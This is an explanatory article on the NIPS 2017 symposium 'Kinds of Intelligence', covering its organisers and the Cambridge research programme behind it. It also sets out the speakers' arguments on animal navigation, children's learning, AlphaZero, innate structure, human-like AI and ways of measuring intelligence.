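# The NIPS 2017 symposium "Kinds of Intelligence: Types, Tests and Meeting the Needs of Society"

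## What was the symposium, and why was it held?

"Kinds of Intelligence: Types, Tests and Meeting the Needs of Society" was a symposium at the 2017 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) in Long Beach, California. On the afternoon and evening of Thursday 7 December, eight speakers from biology, psychology, computer science and politics discussed what kinds of intelligence exist or could exist, how to measure and compare them, and which of them society needs from artificial intelligence (AI). The organisers were José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Valencia; Matthew Crosby of Imperial College London; Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge; and Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

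NIPS, now called NeurIPS, is a leading conference on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve through data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its board adopted the new acronym in November 2018, Gizmodo reported, after critics campaigned against the old one, which they said invited harassment. *NIPS 2017 CBMM Review* (Brewer, 2018) put attendance in 2017 at about 8,000, up from about 5,000 a year earlier, and called NIPS the largest AI conference in the world. Most attendees came for technical results. David Runciman, a Cambridge professor of politics and one of the symposium's eight speakers, wrote in the London Review of Books that the prevailing mood was "remorselessly practical problem-solving", with occasional bursts of euphoria about how far the field had come.

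NIPS (2017) wanted each symposium to present a single broad theme that would suit the main conference audience. Its call for proposals especially invited topics related to the wider impact of AI in society. The symposia took place the day before the workshops, which ran on Friday and Saturday and covered fairly precise research topics for medium-sized audiences. Any conference or workshop ticket covered admission to the symposia, so attendees could be specialists in almost any part of machine learning.

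### The Cambridge programme

The symposium shares its name with a research programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in Cambridge in October 2016. The University of Cambridge (2016) announced the centre as a collaboration with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Huw Price, the philosopher who was the centre's academic director, wrote in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that the money was to last ten years. He described ten interdisciplinary projects. Some were technical, such as how to align AI reliably with human values, and others were in the social sciences and humanities, such as one on AI and democracy.

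Kinds of Intelligence was the project closest to the philosophy of mind and the study of animals. It started from a problem in predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person. Computers already beat people at many single tasks, but nobody could say with confidence whether or when AGI would arrive, partly because researchers did not agree on what general intelligence is, in machines or in animals. According to the Cambridge Department of History and Philosophy of Science, the programme's members planned to combine findings from neurobiology and psychology with work in computer science and robotics, and to use the result to criticise and improve the notions of general intelligence current in AI. Their ultimate aim was "mapping the space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or hybrid, which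 they expected to allow better predictions of AGI and better judgements of its benefits and risks.

The philosopher Marta Halina directed the programme. Its members included Hernández-Orallo, Crosby and the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik, who spoke at the symposium. The Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust funded the programme, and its industry partners were two AI companies, Google DeepMind and Vicarious. Two other organisers held posts in the wider centre. Ghahramani was its deputy director and Weller led its project on trust and transparency, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016).

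Poggio, the fifth organiser, came from MIT, where he directed the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM). Its members included another speaker, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, and its advisers included Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. At least three of the eight speakers therefore had ties to one of the two centres behind the event, so the line-up looks more like a meeting of two research networks, with some invited guests, than a survey of opinion in AI. The speakers did not all think alike, however, and the guests included Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist known as a contrarian about AI.

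The programme continued for some years after the symposium. *Kinds of intelligence*, the programme's page on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's website, lists projects including an "Atlas of Intelligences", which collects research on organisms from bacteria to magpies, and RECOG-AI, which worked from 2021 to 2023 on better tests of what AI systems can do. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded RECOG-AI. By October 2025 Hernández-Orallo was the centre's director of research, and he helped organise King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests* (2025), a Cambridge conference on what should come after the Turing test.

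### The complaint and the landscape

The organisers opened their abstract, which appears in NIPS's *Kinds of intelligence*, by complaining that a focus on specific tasks had held back research in machine learning and AI. They gave four explanations of how researchers came to choose those tasks: a task might seem important in human intelligence, promise practical impact, be convenient for testing and comparing systems, or have been chosen "simply by an accident of research trends".

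Chess, which has a long history in AI, fits at least two of these descriptions. People have long taken skill at it as a sign of intellect, and every game ends in a result that anyone can check. Checkable results matter a good deal in machine learning, where researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Different teams can run their systems on the same benchmark and compare their scores. This makes competition possible, but it also influences what researchers work on. They have less reason to work on an ability that nobody knows how to score, because they can't produce a ranking or a headline result for it. The organisers planned to ask one of their panels why it is so hard to create benchmarks that go beyond specific tasks.

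Instead of the list of tasks, they offered the "intelligence landscape", their name for the whole range of possible intelligent systems. Human intelligence is one region of it. Other animals and existing machines occupy other regions, and much of the landscape is empty because neither evolution nor engineers have yet produced anything there. Their opening slides, *Kinds of Intelligence* (2017), contrast this picture with a "simplistic view of AI" that considers only human intelligence and artificial intelligence. The obvious question on that view is how close a machine has come to us. In the landscape, a machine can be worth building even if it moves away from human intelligence or gets no closer to it.

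The landscape was more a metaphor than a theory. Placing a squirrel, a four-year-old and a Go program in the same landscape requires defining its dimensions and a way to measure each creature or program along them. The organisers' abstract mentioned "many unexplored dimensions" but did not list any. They left it to the second panel to discuss how to characterise the landscape and where in it to find human-like intelligence. The "types" and "tests" in the symposium's title are connected because a claim that there are many kinds of intelligence is hard to check or use without some measurement that works across very different systems.

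The symposium had three aims. The first was to take a broader view of the possible kinds of intelligence, beyond the human one. The second was to improve how intelligence is measured, so that researchers could understand what they were aiming at and recognise a breakthrough. The third was to choose more deliberately which kinds of intelligence to work on, based on what would benefit society.

Runciman's account of the conference in the London Review of Books gives a good reason to resist the complaint. He wrote that machine learning had progressed rapidly in recent years partly because its practitioners had deliberately stopped worrying about what counts as true intelligence. They had found that trying to copy the human mind was a distraction, and that machines did better when left to learn in their own way from large amounts of data. If he is right, the concentration on well-defined tasks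 was a large part of why 8,000 people were in Long Beach. The organisers could have accepted this and still made their complaint, because a field that picks tasks it can score will advance quickly on those tasks but learn little from that success about the abilities it never tried to score. Runciman himself thought that machine learning researchers would eventually have to address the question of what intelligence means.

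The complaint also left open how much attention human intelligence deserves. Human-like AI here means AI designed to learn and think as people do, whatever tasks it performs. It differs from AGI, which is defined by how much a system can do rather than how it does it. A program could in principle match the full breadth of human ability using methods quite unlike ours. A limited program that learned new words from one or two examples, roughly as a small child does, would be human-like in that respect but far from general. Although the organisers had objected to tasks chosen for their place in human intelligence, they gave the first talk of the second session to Tenenbaum, under a title that declared human-like AI important, and asked the last panel whether human-like AI should have priority.

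### The programme and the recordings

The sessions ran from 2 pm to 9.30 pm in a theatre at the Long Beach Convention Center, with breaks for coffee and a light dinner. The table follows the schedule on the MIT centre's page, CBMM's *Kinds of intelligence*, which also marks which items the organisers posted slides or video for.

| Session | Speaker | Title or panel question | Posted |
|---|---|---|---|
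| 1. The intelligence landscape | Lucia Jacobs, biologist, Berkeley | Why the mind evolved: the evolution of navigation in real landscapes | Video |
| | Alison Gopnik, psychologist, Berkeley | The distinctive intelligence of young children: Insights for AI from cognitive development | Slides, video |
| | Demis Hassabis, DeepMind | Learning from first principles | Video |
| | Panel: Jacobs, Gopnik, Hassabis | What intelligent behaviour that AI methods usually leave out can teach researchers, and the reverse | Video |
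| 2. Mapping the intelligence landscape | Joshua Tenenbaum, cognitive scientist, MIT | Types of intelligence: why human-like AI is important | Video |
| | Gary Marcus, psychologist, New York University | The road to artificial general intelligence | Video |
| | Katja Hofmann, AI researcher, Microsoft Research | Video games and the road to collaborative AI | Slides, video |
| | Panel: Tenenbaum, Marcus, Hofmann | How to describe the range of intelligent systems, and where human-like intelligence falls within it | Video |
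| 3. The intelligence landscape society needs | Cynthia Dwork, computer scientist, Harvard | Fair questions | Slides |
| | David Runciman, political theorist, Cambridge | States, corporations, thinking machines: artificial agency and artificial intelligence | None |
| | Panel: Dwork, Runciman, Ghahramani | Should we prioritize research on human-like AI or something different? | None |

The organisers also posted slides and video of the opening remarks, and slides of the closing ones. This brings the total to nine videos, which cover everything up to the dinner break and nothing after it. NIPS had warned in its call for proposals that it could afford to record only a limited number of events, but this does not explain why the coverage stops partway through the day. The videos of the symposia came out on 24 January 2018, according to a NIPS notice, and Brewer wrote the following month that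 material for most of the symposium was on its website. CBMM still directs readers to a copy of that site at the Technical University of Valencia for the files.

### The written record

There are two main written accounts of what the speakers argued. The longer is Runciman's diary in the London Review of Books of 25 January 2018. He describes Hassabis's presentation in detail and Gopnik's more briefly, then argues his own case that corporations are also artificial machines for taking decisions. He was an outsider and found much of the conference's language hard to follow. He hardly mentions some speakers. The closest he comes to Jacobs is a passing remark that the audience heard about the intelligence of plants and animals, and he credits a point about the mistakes of image recognition only to "one of the speakers who followed Hassabis".

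The other account is a news story from the same week, MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero's "Alien" Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI*, about the DeepMind program AlphaZero, which Hassabis had come to present. AlphaZero learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions, receives a reward when they turn out well, and adjusts itself to make rewarded actions more likely. It trained through self-play, improving by playing games against itself. The story names the NIPS conference in Long Beach but not the symposium, though the speakers it reports and the day it gives for Hassabis's presentation, a Thursday, match the programme. It is especially useful for its short reports of Marcus's and Tenenbaum's replies to Hassabis, since Runciman names neither Marcus nor Tenenbaum. Where the two accounts overlap they mostly agree, and both quote Hassabis's phrase "chess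 from another dimension", but they give different figures for how long AlphaZero took to learn the game.

Two of the organisers also gave podcast interviews in Long Beach after the symposium. Crosby's interview came out within a fortnight as TWIML's *Philosophy of Intelligence with Matthew Crosby* (2017). Much of it covers his own research interests, including predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by constantly predicting its sensory input. Hernández-Orallo discussed the symposium's three themes one by one in TWIML's *Kinds of intelligence* (2018), which came out the following May.

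There is little written record of the remaining speakers' talks. The conference's online schedule has a short biography in place of an abstract for Dwork's *Fair questions* (2017), and the two-word title is not enough to reconstruct a 35-minute talk.

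## What can AI learn from animals, children and a program that taught itself chess?

The first session covered three very different learners: animals finding their way, young children, and AlphaZero. Marcus, who spoke later in the day, objected to how DeepMind had described AlphaZero. The work of all four speakers bears on how much innate knowledge a learner needs, meaning structure that evolution or a designer provides before learning begins.

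### Maps made of smells

Lucia Jacobs studies how minds evolved out of simpler kinds of learning, starting with navigation, according to the biography in *Why the mind evolved* (Jacobs, 2017). She made the case at length in a 2012 paper, which the National Academies Press reprinted as *From Chemotaxis to the Cognitive Map* (2013). (Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from a chemical.) Her argument starts from the olfactory bulb, which handles smell. Most parts of a vertebrate's brain grow in predictable proportion to the whole, but the bulb does not. Biologists usually assume that smell is for telling odours apart, and no obvious difference in that skill explains the variation in the bulb's size. Jacobs proposes that smell is primarily for navigation. If so, animals that track things by scent over distance should have large bulbs, however well they tell odours apart.

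Jacobs explains how smells could make a map, starting from the finding that animals often perceive weak and strong concentrations of the same chemical as different smells. A gradual increase in concentration is therefore perceived as a series of bands. Where the bands from two sources cross, they divide the ground into patches, each with its own combination of smells. An animal can tell roughly where it is from the patch it is in, and can predict what it will smell next if it keeps going. If the prediction fails, it has lost its place. Animals can also perceive a mixture as one distinct smell, which can serve as a landmark. The patches quickly provide a coarse map, while a more precise map based on landmarks takes longer to form. With both, an animal can take a shortcut it has never used before.

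Jacobs thinks this began with predators hunting mobile prey in the Cambrian period, which started about 540 million years ago. She also thinks the hippocampus, which mammals use for spatial memory, inherited the double map, and that brains later used the same arrangement to organise memories and concepts unrelated to smell.

Her best evidence comes from homing pigeons. They have larger olfactory bulbs and hippocampuses than pigeons of non-homing strains, and they navigate worse when researchers block their nostrils or cut the olfactory nerve, even if they can still see. People have some of this ability too. In *Olfactory Orientation and Navigation in Humans* (2015), Jacobs, Arter and colleagues led volunteers to a random spot in a room with two odours, disoriented them and asked them to return. Volunteers who could use only smell did better than chance, and better than those who could not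 smell, see or hear. This shows that a smell map is possible, but not that smell evolved to make one. Much of her other evidence comes from comparing brain sizes across species, and Jacobs acknowledged in the 2012 paper that few experiments had separated the two functions in animals other than pigeons.

Her other main subject is tree squirrels, which bury nuts singly and have to find them again. Biologists had assumed that squirrels found them by smell. To test this in *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, Jacobs and Liman (1991) released captive squirrels one at a time into an outdoor arena to bury 10 hazelnuts each, then brought each squirrel back after 2, 4 or 12 days. Squirrels returned to where they had buried their own nuts, even when others had buried nuts close by, according to Live Science's *How Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?* Smell alone would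 not explain why they preferred their own.

In *Caching for where and what*, published three months before the symposium, Delgado and Jacobs (2017) reported a field experiment on whether squirrels also sort what they store. They gave each of 45 wild fox squirrels 16 nuts of four species and mapped the burial sites by GPS. Some squirrels got the nuts one species at a time, and others got them in mixed order. In a statement quoted in Popular Science's *Squirrels are so organized it’s nuts*, Jacobs compared the squirrels' possible strategy to putting fruit on one shelf and vegetables on another.

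The shortcut is probably the most interesting part for AI, because the animal works out how two places are related without having experienced that relation and without language or a teacher.

### Why four-year-olds sometimes beat adults

Runciman reported in the London Review of Books that Gopnik told the audience children "think like theorists" and adults like decision-makers. Young children readily consider unlikely hypotheses but are terrible at planning and getting things done. As people grow up, they gain efficiency but lose plasticity, the readiness to take in things that don't fit what they already believe.

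She had published evidence for this that July. *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (Gopnik, O’Grady and colleagues, 2017) describes tests with a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called "blickets", were placed on it. Some participants first saw it follow an "or" rule, in which any single blicket was enough. Others saw an "and" rule, in which it took two blickets together. Everyone then saw new blocks whose effects fitted either rule. Adults tend to assume "or". The researchers tested who would apply the less usual "and" rule to the new blocks after seeing evidence for it, judging by whether a participant called one particular block a blicket.

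| Age | Called the key block a blicket after "and" training |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 6–7 | 56% |
| 9–11 | 60% |
| 12–14 | 28% |
| Adults | 25% |

After "or" training, only 13 per cent of participants across all ages gave that answer, so people were not just saying yes to every block. When asked to start the machine themselves, 84 per cent of the four-year-olds trained on "and" used more than one block.

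The second experiment tested how people explain each other's behaviour. Participants explained why two dolls played, or refused to play, on toys that might be risky. Western adults tend to explain behaviour by personality (she is brave) even when the evidence points to the situation (that toy is safe). Twelve- to fourteen-year-olds preferred personality when they had no evidence either way, but they gave it up more readily than six-year-olds or adults when the evidence pointed to the situation, so in this experiment flexibility did not decline steadily with age.

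That result shows that accumulated knowledge can't fully explain why some age groups change their minds less easily, at least in social matters. The adolescents knew more than the six-year-olds and had a strong bias of their own, but they still changed their minds more easily. This bears on the first experiment, where four-year-olds may have done well only because they knew less. Adults have met many switches and few machines that need two things at once, so "or" was a sensible guess, though it was wrong in this experiment. Gopnik and her colleagues accept that accumulated knowledge plays a part.

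Gopnik's preferred explanation comes from computer science. A program looking for the best of very many solutions can make small improvements to the one it has, which is quick but may leave it stuck with something mediocre. Or it can try unlikely options, which wastes time but may turn up something much better. A method called simulated annealing starts with big random jumps and gradually makes them smaller, much as a metalworker heats metal and then cools it slowly. Gopnik argued in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020) that evolution produced a similar solution. Because adults feed and protect them, children can explore before they have to be useful.

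The evidence from other laboratories is less consistent. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* cites several experiments in which children tried more alternatives than adults. But it describes the evidence on how this flexibility develops as conflicting, probably because researchers have used such different tasks and populations. Gopnik also told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast that adults do better when the obvious answer is the right one.

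In *Making AI More Human*, Gopnik (2017) suggested that AI could learn from how children combine two abilities. They learn from one or two examples, and they also come up with new concepts. Some programs extract patterns from huge numbers of examples. Others need only a few examples, but somebody has to supply them with hypotheses about how the world works. Gopnik wrote that nobody had much idea how children do both.

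Gopnik went further in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, an essay for the website Edge, describing the human ability to innovate creatively as "still far beyond the purview of AI". That is no longer true in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning". The result doesn't affect her claim about how children learn. She had told Carroll that creativity takes two things, producing many ideas and picking the good ones, and that children excel only at the first. Picking the good ideas is unusually easy in mathematics because a proof can be checked, which isn't possible when a four-year-old is trying to work out why a friend is cross.

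### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a search that looks ahead with a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values that are set by training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described the method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a preprint released the week of the symposium with Hassabis as last author.

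The network takes in a board position and outputs a list of probabilities, p, one for each possible move, and a single number, v. This number estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first the network's parameters are random, so both outputs are worthless.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in training simulates 800 lines of play from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that it has seldom tried, that have led to good positions so far, and to which the network gives a high probability. The program then uses the number of times it chose each first move to calculate a second set of probabilities, π. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually better than the network's initial probabilities.

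The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends with a result, z. It then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the winner badly. The second is large when its initial move predictions differed from the results of the search. The third penalises extreme values of the network's parameters, θ, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, which produces better results to train the network on, and the cycle repeats. For chess, this took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. ChessBase (2017) reported that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand estimated this was like running his laptop for a couple of decades.

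### The match with Stockfish

DeepMind tested the trained AlphaZero in 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Chess programmers were impressed but had complaints. Tord Romstad of the Stockfish team pointed out that the match allowed a fixed minute per move, although his team had put a lot of work into programming when Stockfish should use extra time. DeepMind had also used an older version of Stockfish on an unusual hardware set-up. ChessBase added that Stockfish had played without its opening library or tables of solved endgames, and that DeepMind had published only ten of the games, all of them AlphaZero wins.

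A year later, in *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a much longer test, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six. It also won further matches against a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening library. These results answer the main complaints about the match conditions. But AlphaZero's score fell from 64 per cent in the first match to about 57 per cent in the second, counting a draw as half a point. The two programs also still ran on different kinds of chip, which DeepMind acknowledged were not directly comparable.

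The press accounts of Hassabis's presentation need some correction on training times. Runciman's four hours for chess is the time AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish, while the 24 hours in MIT Technology Review matches the limit that the preprint's summary gives for all three games. Runciman's 72 hours for Go fits an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, better than AlphaZero, which trained on Go for 34 hours according to the preprint and for 13 days according to the 2018 account. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported that after three days of self-play the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and that it trained for 40 days in all. That would also explain Runciman's remark that DeepMind switched the machine off after a month. Hassabis probably talked about both programs, and the diary treats them as one.

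Hassabis was most excited about AlphaZero's style of play. He said it plays "in a third, almost alien, way", different from both humans and other programs. It gave up valuable pieces for advantages that became clear only much later, and once put its queen in a corner in the middle of a fight. He suggested that it could do this because nobody had taught it what each piece is worth.

AlphaZero's chess also resembles human chess, so "alien" is only partly right. During training it discovered on its own the dozen openings that people play most, and it came to give weight to king safety and pawn structure, as human players do. Silver and his colleagues called its search arguably more "human-like" than Stockfish's because it concentrates on a few promising lines. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied thousands of its games, found in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose".

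### What DeepMind built in

Hassabis called his talk "Learning from first principles". Marcus replied from the same stage that a great deal of human knowledge had gone into AlphaZero. The following month he developed the argument in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018), which drew on his lectures at the conference. He wrote that what any mind can do depends on its innate algorithms, its innate ways of representing the world, its innate knowledge and its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa* and mastering Go "without human knowledge". Marcus thought this was plainly wrong, because people had chosen the tree search, programmed in the rules and the board, and designed a network that recognises a pattern wherever it appears on the board.

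Silver and colleagues had published their own list of what they said was all the knowledge they gave AlphaZero. It had the complete rules, which the search uses to determine what position follows a move and when a game is over. The network's inputs and outputs matched the grid of the board. The typical number of legal moves determined how much random exploration the program did, and chess and shogi games that went on too long were scored as draws. They left out the search and the general design of the network because they regarded these as method, not as knowledge of any game. Marcus includes them, so much of the dispute is about what counts as knowledge.

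AlphaZero supports Marcus's argument less well than AlphaGo Zero does. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position makes no difference to play. AlphaZero did not, and it used nearly the same settings for all three games, even though its kind of network suits chess less well than Go, since pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the whole board. Marcus answers that leaving out the Go symmetries was itself a human decision. That's true, but by a standard that strict no program could count as learning from scratch, and Marcus cites a theorem showing that every learner has to start with some assumptions.

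Marcus's argument about the search is stronger. An earlier DeepMind system had learned Atari video games from the screen, the score and the joystick, with no rules and no tree search, so it came much closer to a blank slate. Marcus thought it very unlikely that this system could master Go. If so, part of AlphaZero's strength came from what its designers had added. He suspected that DeepMind had tried this and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

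It is therefore fair to say that AlphaZero learned chess "from first principles", because it worked out openings, sacrifices and the value of a position without human games to copy. But it could not pick up the rules of an unfamiliar game and start learning, as a person can. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Marcus similarly argued that AlphaZero might need retraining from scratch for a larger or smaller board, while a person can switch without starting again.

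He also found it ironic that critics took him for an opponent of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He had long argued for combining it with older techniques that manipulate symbols. AlphaZero's tree search is one of those techniques, so the program was close to what he wanted.

Marcus proposed that AI needs more innate structure. He had drawn up ten candidates for a debate that October with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. They included representations of objects, places and paths, a grasp of causality, and an ability to weigh benefits against drawbacks. LeCun said that none of them had to be innate. Marcus drew on evidence from animals and infants. Some newborn animals can walk and avoid obstacles almost at once, and a baby ibex on a cliff can't learn everything by trial and error because a fall could kill it. But a robot or a program can often fail millions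 of times and keep learning, so engineers may not have to build in everything that evolution had to build into an ibex. Marcus admitted that the case for innate structure was the weaker part of his argument, since nobody had searched systematically for the innate knowledge that would help across many kinds of problem.

### Games that hide nothing

Hassabis's critics at the conference also objected that chess is a game of perfect information, where both players can see everything that matters, and Runciman found this persuasive. A program playing such a game can't misread what has already happened, though it can misjudge what will happen next. Runciman wrote that outside such games, machines still misunderstood language and mistook turtles for rifles. Marcus named games that require other abilities: poker, where some cards are hidden, and Diplomacy, where players must work out what other people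 want in order to form alliances. He argued that success at Go, chess and shogi was good evidence that the same method would work on similar games, but that this evidence got weaker as the problems became less similar.

He was right that chess results could not settle the matter, and AlphaZero never settled it. Other systems have since made a lot of progress in areas that Runciman thought machines had yet to master. Hackenburg and colleagues found in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026) that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion has no complete rulebook, and the other person's beliefs are hidden. In Marcus's terms, this progress owes a great deal to experience, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text. But people wrote most of that text,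 so the models depend heavily on human examples, which AlphaZero did not use.

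## Should AI be human-like, and how can different systems be compared?

Replying to Hassabis, Tenenbaum joked that the intelligence Hassabis and his colleagues had needed to design and build AlphaZero was "almost as impressive as a queen in the corner", MIT Technology Review reported. He argued that anyone who wants human-level AI should study how flexible and creative people are. AlphaZero's makers had chosen the problem, invented a method and got it to work, a much less clearly defined task than playing a board game.

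Tenenbaum builds computer models of how people learn and combines them with experiments, according to the biography in *Types of intelligence* (Tenenbaum, 2017). He and three co-authors had already argued at length for human-like AI.

### The case for human-like AI

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two views of learning. One is that learning means finding patterns that predict the right label or the best move. The other is that it means building a model of how the world works and using it to explain, imagine and plan. A program trained on many pictures of block towers might predict quite well which towers will fall. Someone with a model of the tower can also work out what would happen if the bottom block were made of sponge.

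They think human learning is mainly model-building, and that it starts quickly because children have "start-up software" very early. One part is intuitive physics. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing, so they don't have to relearn this for each new object. Another part is intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. A child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game can assume that the character is seeking rewards and avoiding harm, and so can tell which objects are good or bad without touching any of them.

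Children extend these early models by looking for causes. Lake and his colleagues suggest that children can do this from so few examples because they build new concepts from parts they already have, and because learning one task helps them learn related ones faster. The researchers also wanted to keep neural networks, partly because planning with a detailed model is slow, and a network can learn to approximate the results without going through every step.

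Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had tested part of this in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). People and programs saw a single handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 others. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time, a standard deep network 13.5 per cent, and a network designed for this sort of comparison 8 per cent. The researchers' own program treated each character as a series of pen strokes and had learned from other alphabets how strokes usually go together. It was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time.

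This is good evidence that the right structure can make up for a shortage of examples. But the researchers supplied the idea that characters consist of strokes, much as DeepMind supplied AlphaZero with a tree search. It is harder to identify the equivalent of strokes in a scene such as a kitchen or an event such as a quarrel.

Lake and his colleagues quote the best-known objection to building human-like AI, which comes from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: people learned to fly once they stopped imitating birds and started studying aerodynamics. They reply that ignoring human thinking is a "perfectly reasonable" way to build AI, and that their proposals have little bearing on such work. They add that studying how people solve a problem is worthwhile wherever people still do better than machines, such as in learning concepts and understanding scenes and language.

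That reply gets weaker as machines catch up with people, and they have caught up most in language. Language models learned to hold a conversation without anyone building in a module for intuitive physics or psychology. This is evidence against the idea that engineers have to build in the ingredients, but weaker evidence against the need for the ingredients themselves, because Lake and his colleagues had allowed that a network might learn them from earlier tasks. It mattered to their argument that an ability was present early, whether or not it was innate.

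Many of the psychologists and AI researchers who commented on the paper liked the list of ingredients but disagreed about where the ingredients come from and what form they take. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) responded in *Ingredients of intelligence*, where they grouped the disagreements under three old debates: nature against nurture, whether intuitive knowledge forms coherent theories or only fragments, and whether the mind works with symbols. They looked for ways past these debates instead of taking sides. Their response came out four weeks before the symposium, where Marcus was still arguing about nature and nurture.

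### Catching a pig together

Intuitive psychology is especially useful when two agents have to cooperate. Cooperation was a central problem in Katja Hofmann's work at Microsoft Research, where her team ran Project Malmo, a platform for AI experiments built on the video game Minecraft. Minecraft is a world of blocks in which players can explore, build and meet each other. Malmo let a researcher set up a task there, connect a program to a character, and control what the program saw and what earned it a reward. The tasks could range from a simple maze to a joint building project.

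In 2017 Microsoft used it for the Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge, in which two agents chased a pig around a small pen. Catching the pig earned a large reward but usually took both agents, one blocking each way out. Either agent could instead leave through a gate for a small, safe reward. Each agent had to work out from a few moves whether its partner was trying to help or just wandering about, because leaving was the sensible choice if the partner was no use.

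The winner among 81 teams from 26 countries was HogRider, a program that Xiong, Chen and colleagues described in *HogRider* (2018). It kept hypotheses about its partner's type and updated them as the partner moved. This is a little like intuitive psychology, although HogRider's designers had worked out the possible types in advance.

Hofmann's more recent work has moved from AI that plays games to AI that generates them. In February 2025 she and her colleagues published Muse, a model trained on recordings of people playing the game *Bleeding Edge*. It can generate both game images and a player's controller actions, and the team intended it to help designers try out ideas.

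After her talk at the symposium, Hofmann joined the second panel, listed as Tenenbaum, Marcus and Hofmann (2017), *How can we characterise the landscape of intelligent systems*. The pig chase illustrates why that question is difficult. A high score shows that a program is good at catching pigs with certain partners, but the program might be good at cooperating in general, or it might just have been designed for this task.

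### A test made of every possible task

Benchmarks that go beyond specific tasks are hard to make because any test is a selection of tasks, and someone has to decide which to include and how much each counts. Once the selection is public, a team can also build a program that does well on those tasks and little else.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a radical solution in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which was to leave nothing out. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

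Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. It could be a maze or a game of chess against a particular opponent. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could produce. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

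The definition does not single out human tasks, so in principle it applies to a squirrel, a child or a Go program. Nobody can calculate the result, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find K. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may run for a very long time before they produce anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a program will eventually stop.

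The weights are also a problem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Most of the weight also falls on very simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues met a practical version of this problem when they built a computable test on similar principles and gave it to people and to a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. As Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues reported in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), the people did no better than the algorithm. It is hard to believe that the two were about equally intelligent, so the result suggests a flaw in the test.

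Even a perfect version of the measure would give each agent only one number, which would be enough to rank the agents but would not show what kind of intelligence each one had.

### From scores to abilities

Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* came out the same year as the symposium. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo* (Hernández-Orallo and Steffen), he said that the book never defines intelligence and is mostly about what doesn't work. The book's constructive contribution is to distinguish task-oriented evaluation, which scores a system on particular tasks, from ability-oriented evaluation, which looks for underlying abilities that predict how the system will do on new tasks.

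He explained the difference to Barbara Steffen, his interviewer, with addition. Nobody can do all additions, because some numbers are too long to add. An average score on a set of sums isn't much use either, since it depends on which sums are in the set. If we rank sums by difficulty, using the number of digits, we can say that somebody manages up to five digits in ten seconds. That predicts their success on new sums. He said the number of digits is only a rough guide, because 11111 plus 22222 is easy.

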